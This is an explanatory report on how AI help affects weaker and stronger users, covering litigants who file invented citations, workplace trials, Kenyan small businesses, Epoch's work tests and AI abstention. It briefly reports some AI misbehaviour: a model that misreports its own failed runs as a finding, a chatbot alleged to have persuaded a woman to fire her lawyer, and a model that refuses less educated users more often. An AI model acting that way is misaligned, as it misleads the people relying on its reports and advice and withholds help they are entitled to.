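Schneiders and colleagues measured people's willingness to act on advice, not whether they could spot a mistake in it. One of their examples suggests that spotting a mistake might be hard. A neighbour seems about to knock down a house without permission. The lawyer says that demolition needs planning permission. The AI cites a section of the same law and describes it as covering conservation areas, although the problem doesn't mention one. A reader who didn't know planning law would have little reason to notice the mismatch, and might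 find the AI's answer more convincing because it is more specific.

### What law students gained

Trained users seem to get more from AI. In the first randomised trial of AI help with legal work, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had law students complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained most. Students saved about the same amount of time however fast they were to begin with.

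In a follow-up published in 2025, Schwarcz and other colleagues had upper-level law students do six tasks with one of two newer AI tools or with no AI. The tools were o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on a library of legal sources. Both improved the quality of the students' work, and both raised productivity in most tasks. Students using o1-preview submitted some invented material, while those using Vincent AI submitted about as much of it as students without AI.

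The larger gains of weaker students in the first trial don't settle the worry about users without legal training, because even the weakest law student knows what a citation is for and how to look one up. The researchers also chose the tasks, so nobody could use the AI to pursue a claim that a lawyer would have advised against. The Vincent AI result is more relevant to untrained users, because it suggests that a tool connected to real legal sources can prevent many invented citations without relying on the user to catch them.

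### When the alternative is no help

About 20 million civil cases begin in the US each year, and in 75% of them at least one side has no lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). Many concern evictions, debts or foreclosures, and many defendants lose by default because they never respond. A flawed response to an eviction claim may be better than none, so AI doesn't need to match a lawyer to be useful to these defendants. Similarly, it doesn't need to match a doctor to be useful to people who ask a chatbot about their health because they can't see one.

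Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none would take the cases. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI. He told Law360 Pulse that they have since won several procedural victories, including partly defeating a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Zhong says AI also catches improper citations in the other side's filings. He is not a typical litigant, though, and a suit that survives a motion to dismiss can still fail.

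Other people have better options than AI. James Tyminski, a lawyer who represents defendants, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he believes AI helped write. The court threw out her case, but Tyminski thinks a lawyer would have recovered some money for her. Bloomberg Government describes a lawsuit in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a settled disability claim.

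Courts also offer free help, such as standard complaint forms and self-help centres. A fair test of AI would compare people who use it with similar people who use this free help, but the federal filings data don't allow that comparison. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), is not surprised that people who can't afford lawyers depend on free or cheap AI, but she calls it a scandal that these tools have failed so many of them.

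### Disclosure rules and automatic checks

Courts have mostly responded by placing duties on the person who files. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) describes a rule that the Fifth Circuit considered but decided against. It would have required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. Shah and Levy report that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. UNC Law Library describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, whether or not they used AI.

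A duty to verify makes sense for lawyers, who have the training and the databases. Someone without either may sign the verification certificate in good faith and be wrong. In Canada, a free database called CanLII holds most court decisions, so Liu and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect even people without lawyers to use it to check that a case exists. They recommend similar free access in the US. They found that the guides US courts give to self-represented litigants don't mention AI. They say the guides should explain the risk of invented citations and how to check for them.

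New York legislators are considering a much stricter approach, a bill that would ban AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue chatbot owners who violate the ban. That would protect people from bad advice but also take away the only help some of them have.

AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 short legal passages, many with deliberately added errors, and let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web. It caught 84% of the errors. It reliably found invented cases and mismatched names. It also caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers.

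False alarms were a bigger problem. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 55%. This implies that only about four in ten of its alarms were right. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false. In an ordinary filing with fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms would be wrong, and a person without legal training would struggle to tell which ones to ignore.

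A simple check that each cited case exists would avoid much of this difficulty, if the database behind it were complete. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents automatically at or before filing, with law clerks still involved. A litigant could then remove an invented case before the other side spent time looking for it or a judge had to consider a penalty.

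## Which workers and business owners gain from AI help

In several workplace studies, the least skilled workers gained the most from AI, which is the main evidence against a pessimistic view of what it does for weak users. AI's effects are easier to study in workplaces than in courts, because an employer knows who has the tool and usually measures what each person gets done, while court records don't show which litigants used AI.

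### Customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large software company. The company introduced an assistant, based on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that read each conversation and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

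With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled and experienced agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

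Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on what good agents already did. Ordinary software needs written rules for a good answer, which a skilled agent may not be able to state. A model can instead learn the difference between good and bad conversations from examples. In their first week, new agents then get wording that took a good colleague months to work out. In support of this account, less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones, and agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more.

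The results for rare problems matter most for the question of overlap, because agents have little practice with these problems and the AI has few examples of them, so both might do badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, where agents lacked experience but the system still had enough training data. This finding is from the abstract of the published paper, which is more exact on this point than the 2024 draft.

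An invented example shows why this middle range exists. Suppose a problem comes up once in 2,000 chats. An agent who has handled 1,000 chats has a 61% chance of never having met it, while a model trained on a million chats has about 500 examples. A problem that comes up once in a million chats is new to nearly every agent and appears about once in the model's training data. Because the model is trained on far more chats than an agent handles, both are weak only on the rarest problems.

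The best agents may have relied on the assistant too much. They followed its suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. They may have thought the extra speed was worth it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if the best agents stop producing original solutions, future models will have fewer of them to train on.

Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it broke down and offered no suggestions, they still did better than before they had it, especially if they had used it for longer and followed it closely. In the news experiment, by contrast, people became worse at spotting fake stories after four weeks of help from a chatbot. One possible but untested reason is that support agents see how the customer responds to each reply, whereas the people judging news had less to learn from.

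In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, AI help let customer-service agents identify problems sooner and finish chats faster, and customers gave them better ratings. But customers were just as likely to come back within three days, which suggests that the agents weren't solving more of their problems. In the software company, too, most of the improvement was in speed, and the share of chats that agents resolved rose only a little, though customers became politer and asked for a supervisor less often. A manager who judged the AI only by customers' ratings or politeness would overestimate how much it had helped.

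The Alibaba experiment also found that AI disrupted the work of the top-performing agents. Based on both studies, the best workers have little reason to want the tool, but neither study shows that it harms the weakest.

### Writing, consulting and other set tasks

The other early evidence comes from an online experiment in which Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and rewarded them for good work. A random half could use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time on average, and their work scored 18% higher for quality. Weaker writers accounted for most of the improvement, which narrowed the gap between them and stronger writers.

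The time saved is probably smaller in ordinary work because people have to write prompts and check facts, as Noy said in MIT Alumni's *Study Finds ChatGPT Boosts Worker Productivity for Some Writing Tasks*. If a 30-minute task takes 18 minutes with ChatGPT, 12 minutes of checking would use up the whole saving. Someone who knows the subject might need only two minutes to check, while someone who doesn't might need twenty, or might skip the checking and appear to save the full 12 minutes.

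The participants in this experiment were also writing about their own line of work, so even the poorest writers could presumably tell when a draft got their job wrong. That ability matters most here, and the law students in the first trial of AI help with legal work presumably had it too, including the weakest students, who gained most from GPT-4.

AI that doesn't write text can also narrow gaps between workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a study by Kanazawa and others of a tool that told taxi drivers which routes were likely to have customers. It cut drivers' search time by 5%, and low-skilled drivers gained most. A driver needs no special judgment to follow a suggested route, and loses only a few minutes if there are no customers on it.

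In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for tasks it could do well and for one chosen to be beyond its abilities. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 improved the consultants' answers on tasks it could do well but could make their work worse on tasks beyond its abilities. Most of the improvement came from less skilled consultants, as in the other studies.

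That narrowing occurred on tasks GPT-4 was good at. It doesn't show whether the less skilled consultants also lost the most on the task GPT-4 was bad at, as we would expect if weak users are most at risk. But the study does show that professionals can do worse with an AI than without one, even in their own field, when they can't tell whether the AI is good at a task.

Weaker workers can also gain from an AI without using it well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 review of more than 100 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A weak worker can improve a lot with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone, because they override it when it is right.

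### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

In all of these studies, someone else had chosen the work. Business owners choose their own problems and must put the advice into practice before it can help. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI helps in that setting and found that it widened the gap.

Researchers recruited 640 Kenyan owners of small businesses, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and shops offering printing and internet access. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. In 2023 the researchers randomly gave 322 of them a GPT-4 adviser that they could question over WhatsApp as often as they liked. It was designed to answer with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used.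 Only one of the 640 owners mentioned it when describing changes to their business, so the study effectively compares AI advice with the owners' judgment.

The researchers combined each owner's reported revenue and profit into one measure of performance, which they collected three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began. On average, access to the AI had no detectable effect on this measure. The researchers had also planned in advance to look separately at owners whose businesses had been doing worse or better than the median, and the results differed between the two groups.

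| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | +0.19 (−0.02 to +0.38) |
| Rough equivalent in revenue or profit | −8% | +15% |
| Asked the AI at least one question | 88% | 84% |
| Messages sent to the AI, on average | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Suggestions received, on average | 21.5 | 25.6 |

The loss among weaker owners is better established than the gain among stronger ones. When Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several hypotheses at once, the loss remained statistically significant (p = 0.02) but the gain did not (p = 0.09). *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and describes the gain more cautiously.

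Each half had its own control group, so the result can't come from the tendency of weak performers to improve on a second measurement, which Yu and colleagues warned about in the chest X-ray study.

In Kenya, weaker owners did not rely on the AI noticeably more than stronger ones, so the first part of the worry, that reliance rises as competence falls, did not hold. The differences in how many owners used it and how many messages they sent are small enough to be chance. Weaker owners still ended up worse off than if they had never had the AI, a result that few other experiments have found for weak users.

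Low profits don't necessarily make an owner a weak manager, because they may come from a bad location, a lack of capital or a drought. Two months is also a short time for judging results. An owner who spends money on advertising in September may not see the customers it brings in until December, and would look worse off in the meantime.

### How the explanation changed

In the February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues first argued that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. This explanation is very close to the claim about weak users. One owner asked why a beauty shop that had once been the busiest in the area was now one of the least busy. Another, whose cereal shop was doing well, asked how to expand it. Advice might well help a shop expand, but a shop losing its customers may need money or a new location more than advice.

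The evidence for this was thin. The researchers used a language model to score whether each question's wording was closer to a question from a business in deep trouble or one from a business with few problems. Weaker owners' questions scored about 0.22 standard deviations closer to the troubled end, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.10), though some other analyses gave firmer results. But struggling owners will naturally sound more troubled, and the scale did not measure whether the AI's advice was any worse.

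Hard problems alone also can't explain a loss. If no advice could have saved the beauty shop, the AI should have made no difference. The owner could end up poorer only if acting on the advice cost money, and Otis and colleagues noted that many of the AI's recommendations were expensive to carry out.

Otis and colleagues dropped this explanation in later versions. They sorted the questions by topic and found no clear differences between owners in the weaker and stronger halves. They also trained a program to guess from an owner's questions which half the business was in. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group, and did no better when guessing from the AI's answers. The two groups had apparently asked similar questions and received similar advice.

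In the new explanation, they differed in which advice they acted on. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions and could carry out only a few. Otis and colleagues compared what owners with and without the AI wrote about recent changes to their businesses:

- In the weaker half, 39% of owners without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising. Access to the AI raised this by about 12 percentage points.
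- In the stronger half, owners with the AI used about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" or "headphones", which suggests changes specific to their own business.
- Stronger owners with the AI were also much more likely to mention working with it or learning from it. Among weaker owners the increase was small enough to be chance.

One of the stronger owners began renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café on the AI's advice. Another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts.

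A discount can hurt a struggling shop. Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. A 10% discount halves its profit on each sale, so it must sell twice as many to earn the same. A shop that buys the item for 50 shillings needs to sell only 25% more. Both owners could get the same sensible-sounding advice to offer a discount, and the one with the thin margin would need to know that it didn't suit their shop.

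This explanation is better supported than the first, but the first is still possible. If the original difference of 0.22 standard deviations was real, a program that used it perfectly would guess correctly only about 54% of the time. The confidence interval for the program's accuracy ran from 42% to 58%, so the test could easily have missed a difference of that size.

The evidence also doesn't show that the choice of advice caused the losses. Otis and colleagues randomly assigned which owners got the AI, but the owners chose what to do with it, and the analysis relies on their written survey answers. Weaker owners may have chosen discounts because they couldn't afford alternatives, such as buying gaming accessories to rent out.

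Human mentors might also widen the gap between weak and strong businesses, so the problem may have little to do with AI. According to Otis and colleagues, most earlier studies of business training by people did not report results separately for the two groups. Training by people also costs far more, typically hundreds of dollars per participant compared with a few dollars for the AI.

### What current models still do badly at work

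GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably give Kenyan owners fewer bad suggestions. But recent tests of professional work suggest that the improvement has been uneven. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

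The AI models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgment. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. GPT-6 Astra made a less visible mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

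Most people can see that a chart is cluttered, even if they couldn't design a better one. But to catch the false finding, a reader would have to know that such limits exist and think to check this one, so someone new to the field might well have published it.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI ability. A high rank on that index therefore doesn't mean a model can do such work unaided.

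An obvious way for someone in the Kenyan owners' position to choose among two dozen suggestions is to ask the AI which one is best. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on this kind of open-ended task, so the AI's ranking may not make up for the user's lack of judgment.

These results don't show that weak workers would be worse off with the models, because Epoch compared the AI with its own staff, who are good at this work. If a beginner working alone would meet only 40% of the requirements, a draft that meets 65% would be a large improvement. But as Hong and colleagues point out, a person still has to find and fix each mistake in such a draft. An expert can do that, but a beginner may have to hand in the draft as it is.

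For some tasks, such as making basic charts, a beginner with AI can do about as well as an expert. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step.

### When the weakest gain and when they lose

The support agents and the Kenyan owners fit together if what matters is how many of the AI's suggestions are good. Let *g* be the share of suggestions that would help the user. Let *t* be the chance that the user adopts a helpful suggestion, and *f* the chance that they adopt a harmful one. Then:

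share of adopted suggestions that help = *gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

Suppose a discerning user adopts 60% of helpful suggestions and 20% of harmful ones, while an undiscerning user adopts 40% of each.

| Suggestions that would help | Adopted suggestions that help: discerning user | Adopted suggestions that help: undiscerning user |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 56% | 30% |

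When nearly all of the AI's suggestions are good, the ability to judge them hardly matters, and weaker workers gain more because their own work has more room for improvement. This was probably true of the support agents, whose assistant dealt with one company's products and a limited range of problems. When only half of the suggestions are good, a user who can't tell which ones are good adopts as many harmful ones as helpful ones, and may do worse than if they had adopted none. Otis and colleagues give much the same explanation for why their results differ from earlier ones. Earlier experiments mostly used well-defined tasks on which the AI's suggestions were all useful or all harmful, while the Kenyan owners had to choose from a mixture.

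The mammogram experiment shows this pattern among people doing the same task with the same tool. The gap between inexperienced and very experienced radiologists was under 3 points when the AI's suggestion was right and about 26 when it was wrong. If they kept responding the same way, the gap would be about 4 points with an AI that was right 95% of the time and 14 points with one that was right half the time.

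The condition doesn't explain why the best support agents did slightly worse work with AI, since they should have been the most able to reject a poor suggestion. They may have accepted replies that were good enough to save time. The condition also doesn't explain why experience didn't predict which radiologists benefited from AI when reading chest X-rays.

The support agents and the Kenyan owners are also only loosely comparable. The study of agents measured issues resolved per hour, while the study of owners measured revenue and profit. The agents worked for a company that had already decided what they should do, and the owners bore the losses from their own mistakes. Any of these differences could partly explain why weaker agents gained and weaker owners lost.

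A more direct test would give some struggling owners the AI's full list of suggestions and others a list that an experienced mentor had screened. If the owners with the screened list gained, their trouble was judging the advice. If they still lost money, the cause would more likely be a lack of capital or problems that advice can't solve.

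## AI systems that decline to answer or signal doubt

An AI system could do some of this screening itself by withholding the answers most likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Abstention would have helped in the film experiments, where the AI's advice was almost always wrong. Without that advice, participants would have had to use their own memory or say "I don't know", which they seldom did when the AI answered, even when paid for accuracy.

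### How abstention works

An AI system that can decline to answer estimates the chance that its answer is right, and answers only if the estimate is above a threshold chosen by its designers. *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* gives the example of a medical system that outputs "I'm uncertain" unless it is 90% certain. Designers can set the threshold by running the system on cases with known answers and checking how often it is right when its estimate is above each possible threshold.

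A higher threshold avoids more wrong answers but also loses more right ones. In the earlier example, the user deferred to the uneven AI on 40 unfamiliar questions, and it was right on 55% of them. Suppose the AI correctly estimates that it has an 80% chance of being right on half of these questions and a 30% chance on the rest. The table shows what happens if the user answers the questions the AI declines.

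| Threshold | Right answers from the AI | Wrong answers from the AI | Total right: user who scores 40% alone | Total right: user who scores 70% alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| 50% | 16 | 4 | 24 | 30 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 16 | 28 |

The 50% threshold removes 14 wrong answers and 6 right ones. The stronger user gains 8 correct answers, but the weaker user gains only 2 because they get most of the declined questions wrong on their own. At 90%, the weaker user does worse than with no threshold.

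To get the most right answers, an AI should answer only when it is more likely to be right than the user would be alone, so the confidence threshold for answering should be lower for weaker users. A high threshold makes sense when errors do serious harm. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and the user would otherwise do nothing, the AI should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

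*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that, in one test on images of the digestive tract, an AI was right on 68% of all images and on 85% of the quarter it was most confident about. The improvement came mainly from recognising normal images, and the AI still found only 61% of the abnormalities in that quarter. The trade-off is that an expert would have to review the other three-quarters of the images.

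Abstention also depends on how well the system can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable estimates are harder to get from language models than from earlier predictive systems. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research finding that medical models rarely abstain where it matters clinically. No reasonable confidence threshold would have stopped the trivia agent that answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. Checking a legal citation against a database avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's confidence.

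### How people react when an AI declines

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. On two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random, this group saw only "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

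| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 people who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among less confident people was small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions probably was not (p = 0.016). People's reactions to abstention depended on how capable they felt, as deference does in general. The accuracy of their first answers did not predict their reactions.

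Abstention seems to have kept confident people interested in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice took it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes declined, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 answers. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort, which confident participants did report. But by their own estimate, reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of difference in acceptance.

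All the advice in this experiment was good, including the advice the AI withheld. The experiment therefore shows how people react when an AI declines to answer, but not whether declining protects them from errors.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that protection in the experiment with 259 US clinicians mentioned earlier. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers knew were mostly wrong. The table shows how accurately clinicians diagnosed the conditions those predictions concerned.

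| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Physicians | about 65% | 59% | 63% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | about 72% | 51% | 66% |

Here the less-trained clinicians gained most from abstention, although the study was too small to test the difference between professions. They seem to have been at least as accurate as physicians when working alone, but wrong predictions misled them more. Abstention can therefore help easily swayed people a lot, provided they can do the task themselves. It would probably help less in practice, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

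### Whether the remaining answers look too safe

When a website puts warnings on some claims, readers may think the unmarked ones are more accurate than they are. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) calls this the implied truth effect. Similarly, when an AI declines to answer some questions, users might assume that someone has checked the answers it does give.

Wolczynski and colleagues looked for a similar effect and found no sign that abstention made confident participants trust the advice they did receive more. Less confident participants became, if anything, less willing to accept it. But participants saw only two refusals in about 15 minutes, and the AI never gave a wrong answer, so the study could not test whether abstention leads people to accept wrong advice.

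When the AI declined to answer, clinicians missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% when they had no AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. They also missed about 35% more of the treatments patients needed, which was a statistically significant increase. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily, or that clinicians took the missing answer to mean the condition was absent. Only the first explanation involves giving too much weight to the remaining answers.

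This problem may be smaller when people have only one thing to decide. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) had people look for animals in wildlife photographs. Telling them that the AI had deferred, without showing its prediction, improved their performance.

### Showing the AI's confidence

A system can also give its answer with its confidence and let the user decide whether to rely on it. Users still get the answer, but this helps only if the confidence correlates with accuracy and users act on it.

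People can learn to correct for an AI's badly calibrated confidence if they get quick feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence alone whether it was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 rounds. Those with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time at first and 87% by the end. When high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Patients and litigants seldom get 50 rounds of feedback, so they need an AI whose confidence is calibrated from the start.

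Without feedback, confidence labels have little effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and that of answers marked low-confidence at 3.62. In earlier interviews, one person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer. The labels might matter more to someone who sees many answers and can compare them.

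Even accurate probabilities may not help much. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people law-school logic questions and an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's probability for each option scored 47.0%, and those who saw only its answer scored 48.5%. An AI-written explanation raised the score to 72.5%, but explanations did not help on visual puzzles. Each group had only 20 people. The findings on explanations fit five studies cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

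Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts gave calibrated AI probabilities too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. When the AI handled the cases where its confidence was high, hiding its assessments of the other cases from the fact-checkers made almost no difference to accuracy. Abstaining on the uncertain cases would therefore have reduced accuracy very little.

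The way an AI expresses doubt can help users make better use of its answers. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an earlier experiment found that opening with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when researchers adjusted the AI's calibrated confidence to account for how people tend to misjudge probabilities.

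It isn't clear whether novices benefit from confidence displays as much as experts. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians rated outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. Showing where the AI was uncertain raised their trust in it by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.9 points among residents, who are junior doctors. This result doesn't show whether the residents became better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

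### Answering before seeing the AI's view

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer, such as having them answer first. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians took an extra step meant to help them judge whether to trust the AI. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for ten physicians who did not take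 the step, but the difference was not significant.

Answering first may hurt weak users if they stick with a wrong answer. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles before seeing the answers of an AI they were told was about 76% accurate. Their score rose only from 37% to 50%, and the more confident they had been in their own answers, the less willing they were to switch. In the separate comparison, people who saw an AI's answers from the start scored between 54% and 61%, even though that AI was right only 60% of the time. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that answering first hurts.

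Jabbour and colleagues also cite research suggesting that such measures may work only for people with some expertise in the task. Few studies could confirm this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, only two recruited people with experience of the subject or of AI. Measures meant to improve reliance helped in seven of the 22, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Telling users where they tend to err

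Agarwal and colleagues' finding about overconfidence suggests another approach, telling people which kinds of question they usually get wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. In the logic-question experiment, practice with feedback hardly changed how often people took the AI's advice. Teaching medical students about sun-damaged skin improved their own skill but not their use of AI. Neither experiment compared novices with experts.

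A system could also use this information itself. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI chose when to abstain based on each person's strengths, which made its advice more likely to improve on that person's first judgment. This requires a record of the user's past decisions, which an employer might have but a chatbot answering a stranger would not.

### When declining leaves someone with nothing

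The main objection to abstention is that it takes help away from people who have no alternative. Someone who can't see a doctor has only their own judgment to rely on when a chatbot declines to answer. Refusals may also be more common for the people who most need an answer. Claude 3 Opus, for example, refused more often when the user was described as a less educated non-native speaker.

Wolczynski and colleagues recommend abstention for confident, experienced users and consistent advice for those who depend on guidance. The threshold example supports this when errors do little harm. When errors do serious harm, the same policy would give the most doubtful answers to the people least able to reject them.

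But a system that doubts its answer doesn't have to stay silent. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests whether medical language models answer, ask for more information or pass the case to someone else. Asking helps when the user knows something the AI doesn't, as it did in the Fitbit study. It is especially useful to people who don't know which symptoms to mention, but it can't make up for medical knowledge the model lacks.

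A referral can help if the user is able to follow it. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, argues that a system should consider whether the person taking over is likely to do better. A car that hands control back to a drunk driver fails this test, and driver monitoring may not detect that the driver is drunk. Sending a patient to a doctor they can't afford also fails it.

For that patient, a doubtful answer may still be better than none, although Warren and colleagues' results suggest that a low-confidence label would do little to make the patient cautious. A chatbot could instead withhold only the part it is unsure of. It might decline to say what is causing someone's dizziness, but still tell them to call an ambulance if one side of their body feels weak.
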